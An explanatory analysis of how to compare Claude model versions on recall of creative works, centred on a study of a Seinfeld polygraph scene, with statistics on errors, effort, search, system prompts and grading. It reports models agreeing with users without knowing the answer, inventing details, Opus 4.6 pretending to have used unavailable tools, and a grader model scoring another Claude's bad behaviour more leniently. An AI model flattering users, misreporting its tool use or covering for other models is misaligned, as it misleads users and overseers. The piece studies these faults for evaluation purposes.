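A newer version can make fewer errors on one kind of question and more on another, and the test settings can change which version looks better. In shubhamg's study of the polygraph scene in *Seinfeld*, Claude Opus 5 wrongly corrected an accurate user far less often than Opus 4.8 did, but made more errors when the question was short and plain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports a similar trade-off on factual questions: Opus 5 gives more right answers than Opus 4.8, but also more wrong ones.

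### One scene, six models

Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, the night before shubhamg meant to publish. Within a day, the author sent it the same prompts, typos included, and later added runs on other Claude models. The table shows how many replies were wrong about who took the test. In the last three columns, the user has correctly named Jerry.

| Model | Neutral question | Misspelt message | Misspelt message, app's system prompt | Tidied message, app's system prompt |
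|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 1 of 180 | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Opus 5 | 7 of 90 | 2 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Fable 5 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 5 of 36 | 5 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 8 of 36 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 36 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 4 of 36 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

With only 30 replies per model, each count needs a margin of error. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate one for a small sample:

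interval = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of wrong replies, n is the number of replies, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For Opus 4.8 on the misspelt message, p is 19/30, so the interval is 0.618 ± 0.163, or about 46% to 78%. For Opus 5, p is 2/30, so the interval is 0.116 ± 0.097, or about 2% to 21%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), puts the lower limit for Opus 5 below zero.

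The two intervals are far apart, so Opus 5 is almost certainly less likely to make this error when it receives this message. The results for the tidied message are no evidence of such an improvement, because chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as 5 against 3 about seven times in ten.

The rise in errors on the neutral question is less certain. Opus 4.8's 180 replies came from runs with different wordings and system prompts. In a later run with matched wordings and effort levels, Opus 4.8 made no errors in 80 replies. Opus 5's 90 replies include the first ten, where one error prompted the larger run. Without those ten, Opus 5 made 6 errors in 80 replies, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in 35. Opus 5 is probably worse at the neutral question, but one more run could change that conclusion.

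Which model makes fewer errors about this scene therefore depends on how people ask, and no one knows what share of users send the misspelt message rather than the neutral question. If every user sends one or the other, then at the rates in the table, Opus 5 makes fewer errors overall when more than about 11% send the misspelt message, and Opus 4.8 makes fewer when the share is lower.

A user can't judge whether a newer version is better by trying the question once. If Opus 5 is wrong 7% of the time, a user needs more than 40 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing even one error. shubhamg did see one in the app, where Opus 5 put George in the chair and invented a girlfriend for him called Tara.

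The table also counts only the main fact. When Opus 5 correctly named Jerry, it still often invented a name for the police officer, such as Celia, Gretchen or Gail. Someone who wanted her name would find the new model less of an improvement.

### Agreement that looked like knowledge

On the misspelt message, Sonnet 4.6 looked much better than Opus 4.8. Sonnet confirmed Jerry in 31 of 36 replies and declined to answer in the other five. But when shubhamg asked the neutral question, Sonnet was wrong every time, naming George in 20 replies and Elaine in 16. In the first test, it had apparently agreed with a user who happened to be right, without recalling the scene.

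Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, declined to answer the neutral question all 36 times, and shubhamg praises it for recognising that it didn't know. But it confirmed Jerry in 19 of 36 replies to the misspelt message, and by the same reasoning those confirmations were probably agreement too. Someone who tested it with only the misspelt message would have counted them as knowledge.

Sonnet 5 reversed part of this pattern. It answered the neutral question correctly in 31 of 36 replies, so it could usually recall the scene. But it wrongly corrected the user in 8 of 36 replies to the tidied message. Anyone comparing the two Sonnets on that message alone would conclude that the newer one was worse at recalling the scene.

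shubhamg also compared Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 on eight facts, with five replies per fact for each kind of premise, and concluded that they fail in opposite directions. Opus 4.7 accepts false statements, on this account, and Opus 4.8 rejects true ones. The totals only half support it:

| Error | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a true premise | 1 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Accepted a false premise | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

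The models accepted false premises about equally often. The difference is in the first row, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in nine. The preregistered prediction was that Opus 4.8 would do worse than 4.7 on facts with a tempting wrong answer. The totals across both rows, 11 errors against 7, neither confirm this nor rule it out.

### Why more samples don't help with other works

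If shubhamg had sent Opus 4.8 the misspelt message 3,000 times instead of 30, the confidence interval around 63% would have shrunk to a few percentage points, but the result would still have described only one message about one scene. A model's error rate differs from scene to scene, and repeating one question doesn't measure that variation.

This has a simple formula. Suppose a tester asks q questions about different works, picked at random, and collects s replies to each:

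variance of the average error rate = B ÷ q + W ÷ (q × s)

B is the variance of the true error rate between questions, and W is the average variance between replies to the same question. More replies shrink only the second term. Imagine that a model is wrong 20% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between questions, so that B is 0.04 and W is 0.12. The typical error in the tester's estimate, which is the square root of the variance, would then be:

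| Questions | Replies to each | Total replies | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 21 points |
| 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 20 points |
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 7 points |

Repeats are still useful for studying why a model gets one particular scene wrong.

The formula also assumes that the tester picks questions at random, but shubhamg included the polygraph question because Opus 4.8 had got it wrong in the app. Suppose two models each get 10% of scenes wrong, and their errors are independent. If a tester keeps only the scenes that the older model got wrong, the newer one will get about 90% of them right and look much better. The newer model can only look equal or worse if the tester instead keeps only the scenes that the older one got right.

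Anthropic acknowledges this problem in one of its own tests in the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8. It built the test, a set of 500 requests for tools that weren't available, by looking for cases where Opus 4.6 pretended to have used one. Anthropic warns that Opus 4.6 will therefore score lower than other models on this test.

### Thinking effort

On the neutral question, Opus 5 made six of its seven errors in the 25 replies at low thinking effort. It made none in 45 replies at medium and high effort, and one in 20 at maximum. Its overall error rate of 8% therefore depends on how many requests shubhamg made at each level. A tester using only low effort would have reported 24%, while one using only high effort would have found no difference from Opus 4.8.

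Higher effort did not help with every prompt. On the two misspelt tests and the tidied one, Opus 5 made eight errors, four at low effort and four at high. Sonnet 5's results varied more with the prompt. It got the neutral question wrong only at low effort or with thinking off, and it wrongly corrected the misspelt message only at high effort. On the tidied message, nearly all of its errors came at low effort. Sonnet 4.6 was wrong about the neutral question at every setting, but it named George in 11 of 12 replies with thinking on high and Elaine in 11 of 12 with thinking off.

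Running two versions at the same effort label only partly solves the problem, because "high" may not mean the same amount of reasoning in both. Readers can check this if the tester reports how many tokens each model used.

### Web search

A model with a search tool can correctly answer a question about a scene it doesn't remember. In the Claude app, Sonnet 4.6 was right about the polygraph because it searched. When it was asked neutrally and answered from memory, it never named Jerry. A user comparing Sonnet with Opus 4.8 in the app would have concluded that Sonnet knew the episode better.

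shubhamg tested how readily five models search by offering them a tool they could use or ignore. The tool never returned any results, because the study recorded only whether a model tried to search or began to answer. Each model received 12 requests in each of four settings.

| Model | Searched, no system prompt, low effort | Searched, no system prompt, high effort | Searched, app's prompt, low effort | Searched, app's prompt, high effort | Wrong when it answered from memory |
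|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 1 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 18 of 45 |
| Opus 5 | 1 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 0 of 33 |
| Fable 5 | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 35 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 0 of 5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | Never answered from memory |

Opus 4.8 rarely used the search tool, even though it needed it. Opus 5 used it every time at high effort with no system prompt, which shubhamg counts as one of its main improvements. But with the app's system prompt, Opus 5 searched in only two of 12 cases at high effort, which nearly eliminated the difference.

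Opus 5 made no errors in 33 replies from memory, but the Wilson interval runs from 0% to about 10%, so this result can't rule out the 7% to 10% error rates found in the tests without a search tool. Because no search ran, the experiment also can't show how often the models would have found the right episode and read it correctly.

### System prompts, and a lyrics test that measures a rule

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its consumer apps, and Willison keeps a collection that shows how they change. The prompt for Fable 5.1 has a new rule against reproducing lyrics. A lawsuit by Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell over lyrics in Anthropic's training data became public within days of the change, and Willison suspects the two are connected.

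Suppose a tester asked for 50 choruses in the app and got 20 from Fable 5 and none from Fable 5.1. The result would measure how well Fable 5.1 follows a rule, and its weights might hold all 50 choruses. But the tester could mistake the result for a sign that the new model had forgotten the songs, or had become more honest about not knowing them.

Because the rule extends to pasted lines, it could also interfere with tests of reading. Fable 5.1 might refuse to quote a line from a song that the tester wrote for the experiment and included in the prompt, and the tester couldn't tell from the refusal whether the model had read the line. Questions about a name or an event avoid most of this problem because the rule allows Claude to describe and analyse a work. Testing through the API removes the app's prompt, but a model may also have learned in training to refuse requests for lyrics.

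Willison also found that the new prompt adds an instruction to keep replies brief and focused. This could make Fable 5.1 seem more accurate even if its memory were unchanged, because a shorter reply contains fewer details that could be wrong. If a model invents one detail in ten, a reply with 20 details has about a 12% chance of containing no inventions, while a reply with five has about a 59% chance. A tester should count errors per claim as well as per reply, and check that the shorter replies still answer the question.

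A system prompt can change while the model's name stays the same. Anthropic updated Haiku 4.5's prompt in January 2026, three months after the model's release, and changed Opus 4's prompt twice. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) argues that such changes make models and products a moving target. Outsiders also can't see every change. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a rule missing from its published prompt, it described further instructions that Anthropic doesn't publish, including some on memory and web search.

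### Training cutoffs and changing names

A newer model usually has a later training cutoff, so it may have trained on works that the older one did not. Anthropic gives May 2026 as the cutoff for Opus 5 and June 2026 for Fable 5.1. A story published in early June 2026 would fairly test how Opus 5 handles an unknown work, but Fable 5.1 may have trained on it. Comparing the two fairly requires a story published after both cutoffs.

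A test can also end up in a newer model's training data. shubhamg posted the questions, transcripts and correct answers online, and later models may learn from them that Jerry took the polygraph. This can't explain Opus 5's improvement, because its training data ends two months before the post. For models trained after July 2026, a correct answer to this question will be weaker evidence of general improvement.

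The model named on a reply may not be the one that wrote it. When Anthropic's safety filters block a request to Opus 5, the system may pass it to Opus 4.8. For Fable 5.1, the company tested Opus 4.8 as the substitute on cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 on those about biology or AI research. A question about a sitcom should rarely trigger a switch, but one about a thriller involving a hacker or an engineered virus might. Someone comparing Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 might then not notice that both answers came from Opus 4.8.

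Two model names can also refer to the same set of weights. Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offers only to approved users, has the same weights as Fable 5.1 and fewer restrictions. Any difference between their answers would come from the safeguards, the settings or chance.

Once a company withdraws an older model, nobody can test it on new questions. Developers have already replaced most of the models in the studies of lyrics and novels. Comparing those models' old scores with a new model's would mix the effects of changes in the model with the effects of changes in the prompts, settings and grading.

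### A grading rule that only recognised George

To avoid reading every reply, shubhamg first used a simple rule that treated the first character named in a reply as its answer. The rule produced roughly ten false findings. It marked answers about *Django Unchained* as wrong because the film's title contains a character's name. On some history questions, it counted models as almost always accepting a false premise, although they never did and had repeated the false name to correct it.

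The rule counted four of Opus 5's replies as errors because they began by mentioning George's girlfriend. Mentioning her was a mistake, but not the one the study was measuring, since all four replies had Jerry taking the test.

With Sonnet 5, the rule failed in the opposite direction, scoring wrong replies as correct. When users correctly named Jerry, Sonnet 5 sometimes replaced him with Elaine or Kramer and invented a plot for a real episode, such as "The Chicken Roaster". The rule checked only for Jerry and George, so it passed replies that mentioned Jerry even if they said the character was Elaine and not Jerry. Sonnet 5 made wrong corrections in 13 of 108 replies to users who had named Jerry, a rate of 12%. The rule passed 12 of those 13, which would have put the rate below 1%.

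A grader built from one model's errors can therefore make the next model look better just because it fails in a new way. Adding Elaine and Kramer to the list would fix this case, but the grader could still miss other new errors. It is safer to define the right answer, accept only replies that clearly give it, and send everything else to a reader.

Someone also needs to read a sample of the replies that the rule labelled correct. It labelled 109 of Sonnet 5's 144 replies correct, but 12 of those were incorrect. A random sample of 20 from the 109 would have had about a 92% chance of including at least one of the errors.

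The Claude models that replaced the rule as graders could also be biased. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 scores bad behaviour about 0.1 points more leniently on a ten-point scale when told that another Claude produced it. A bias that small couldn't explain a drop from 19 errors to two, but it could matter in a close comparison between companies. Removing the model names from the replies would reduce it.

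### What developers measure

Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 without search on four sets of factual questions. It gave fewer wrong answers than five other Claude models on every set, mainly because it abstained more. It also scored highest on a test of false premises, in which a model is asked whether something exists and how it is used, and succeeds only if it rejects the premise both times.

The system card doesn't describe a matching test with true premises. A model that rejected every premise would get a perfect score on the false-premise test, so that test couldn't have revealed the fault that shubhamg found in the same model two months later. The honesty section of the Opus 5 card doesn't include the false-premise test, so readers can't compare the two models on it.

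For factual questions, the Opus 5 card uses one of the earlier four sets, the public part of AA-Omniscience. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 had 11% higher accuracy than Opus 4.8 and a 6% higher hallucination rate, and that it abstained less often. If these figures are percentage points, Opus 5 scores higher than Opus 4.8 only when the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 1.8 times the credit for a right one. Anthropic also found what it calls a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

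The September card also reports mixed results. On AA-Omniscience, Mythos 5.1 gave more right answers and more wrong answers than Mythos 5, and its net score was slightly lower, though within the margin of error. But in a separate audit with simulated conversations, it misrepresented files, tool results and earlier messages less often than previous models. So it seems to have become more faithful to its prompt but not more reliable from memory, a difference that a single "hallucination" figure would not show.

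Results from outside Anthropic also depend on the measure. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a revision of the test released in October, has a different leader on each of three scores:

| Measure | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions answered correctly | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all that were not correct | Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Correct minus wrong | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 |

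The published scores imply that Fable 5.1 got about 22% of the questions wrong, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got only about 5% wrong. Carbon ranks first on the net score even though it answered only about 59% correctly. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, ranks second with 48.

When Artificial Analysis revised its test to remove questions that had become too easy, most models scored lower, even though the models themselves had not changed. Anyone comparing an old model's score on the first version with a new model's score on the second could mistake the effect of the revision for a decline. There is little sign that models have learned the published questions, since scores on public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models.

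All of this is only indirect evidence about creative works. A model could improve on AA-Omniscience and still wrongly say that George took the polygraph test. shubhamg's study doesn't include Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.1.

### What a fair comparison needs

To compare two versions on songs, books or films, a tester needs to change the model and keep everything else the same. The table lists the main conditions.

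| Condition | Keep the same | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Works and questions | One list, chosen without looking at either model's answers | The number of works and how the tester chose them |
| Wording | Identical prompts, including neutral questions, true premises and false premises | The full text, with typing mistakes |
| Thinking effort | The same levels for both models | Results at each level, with the tokens used |
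| Search | Off for a test of memory, or the same tool for both | How often each model searched |
| System prompt | The same text, or none | The text and the date |
| Model | An exact identifier, with no substitute models | The identifier, training cutoff and test dates |
| Grading | The same reader or grader, who can't see which model wrote a reply | Correct, wrong, abstained and refused, counted separately |

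A comparison meant to help someone choose between two apps can leave search and each company's system prompt switched on. It then measures the whole product on the day of the test, so a better result doesn't show that the new model recalls more.

Because both models answer the same questions, the tester can compare them scene by scene. Suppose the test covers 40 scenes, and the models do equally well on 28, the newer one does better on nine, and the older one does better on three. This result doesn't clearly show that the newer model is better, because a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3 would occur about one time in seven even if neither model had an advantage. With four times as many scenes and the same proportions, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than one time in 1,000.

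The tester should also publish all the raw replies, so that anyone can regrade them when a better method or a new kind of error turns up, even if the developer has withdrawn the model and nobody can rerun it. shubhamg's first error rates for Opus 4.8 on the misspelt and tidied messages were 70%, 43% and 20%, and rereading the saved replies changed them to 63%, 47% and 17%.
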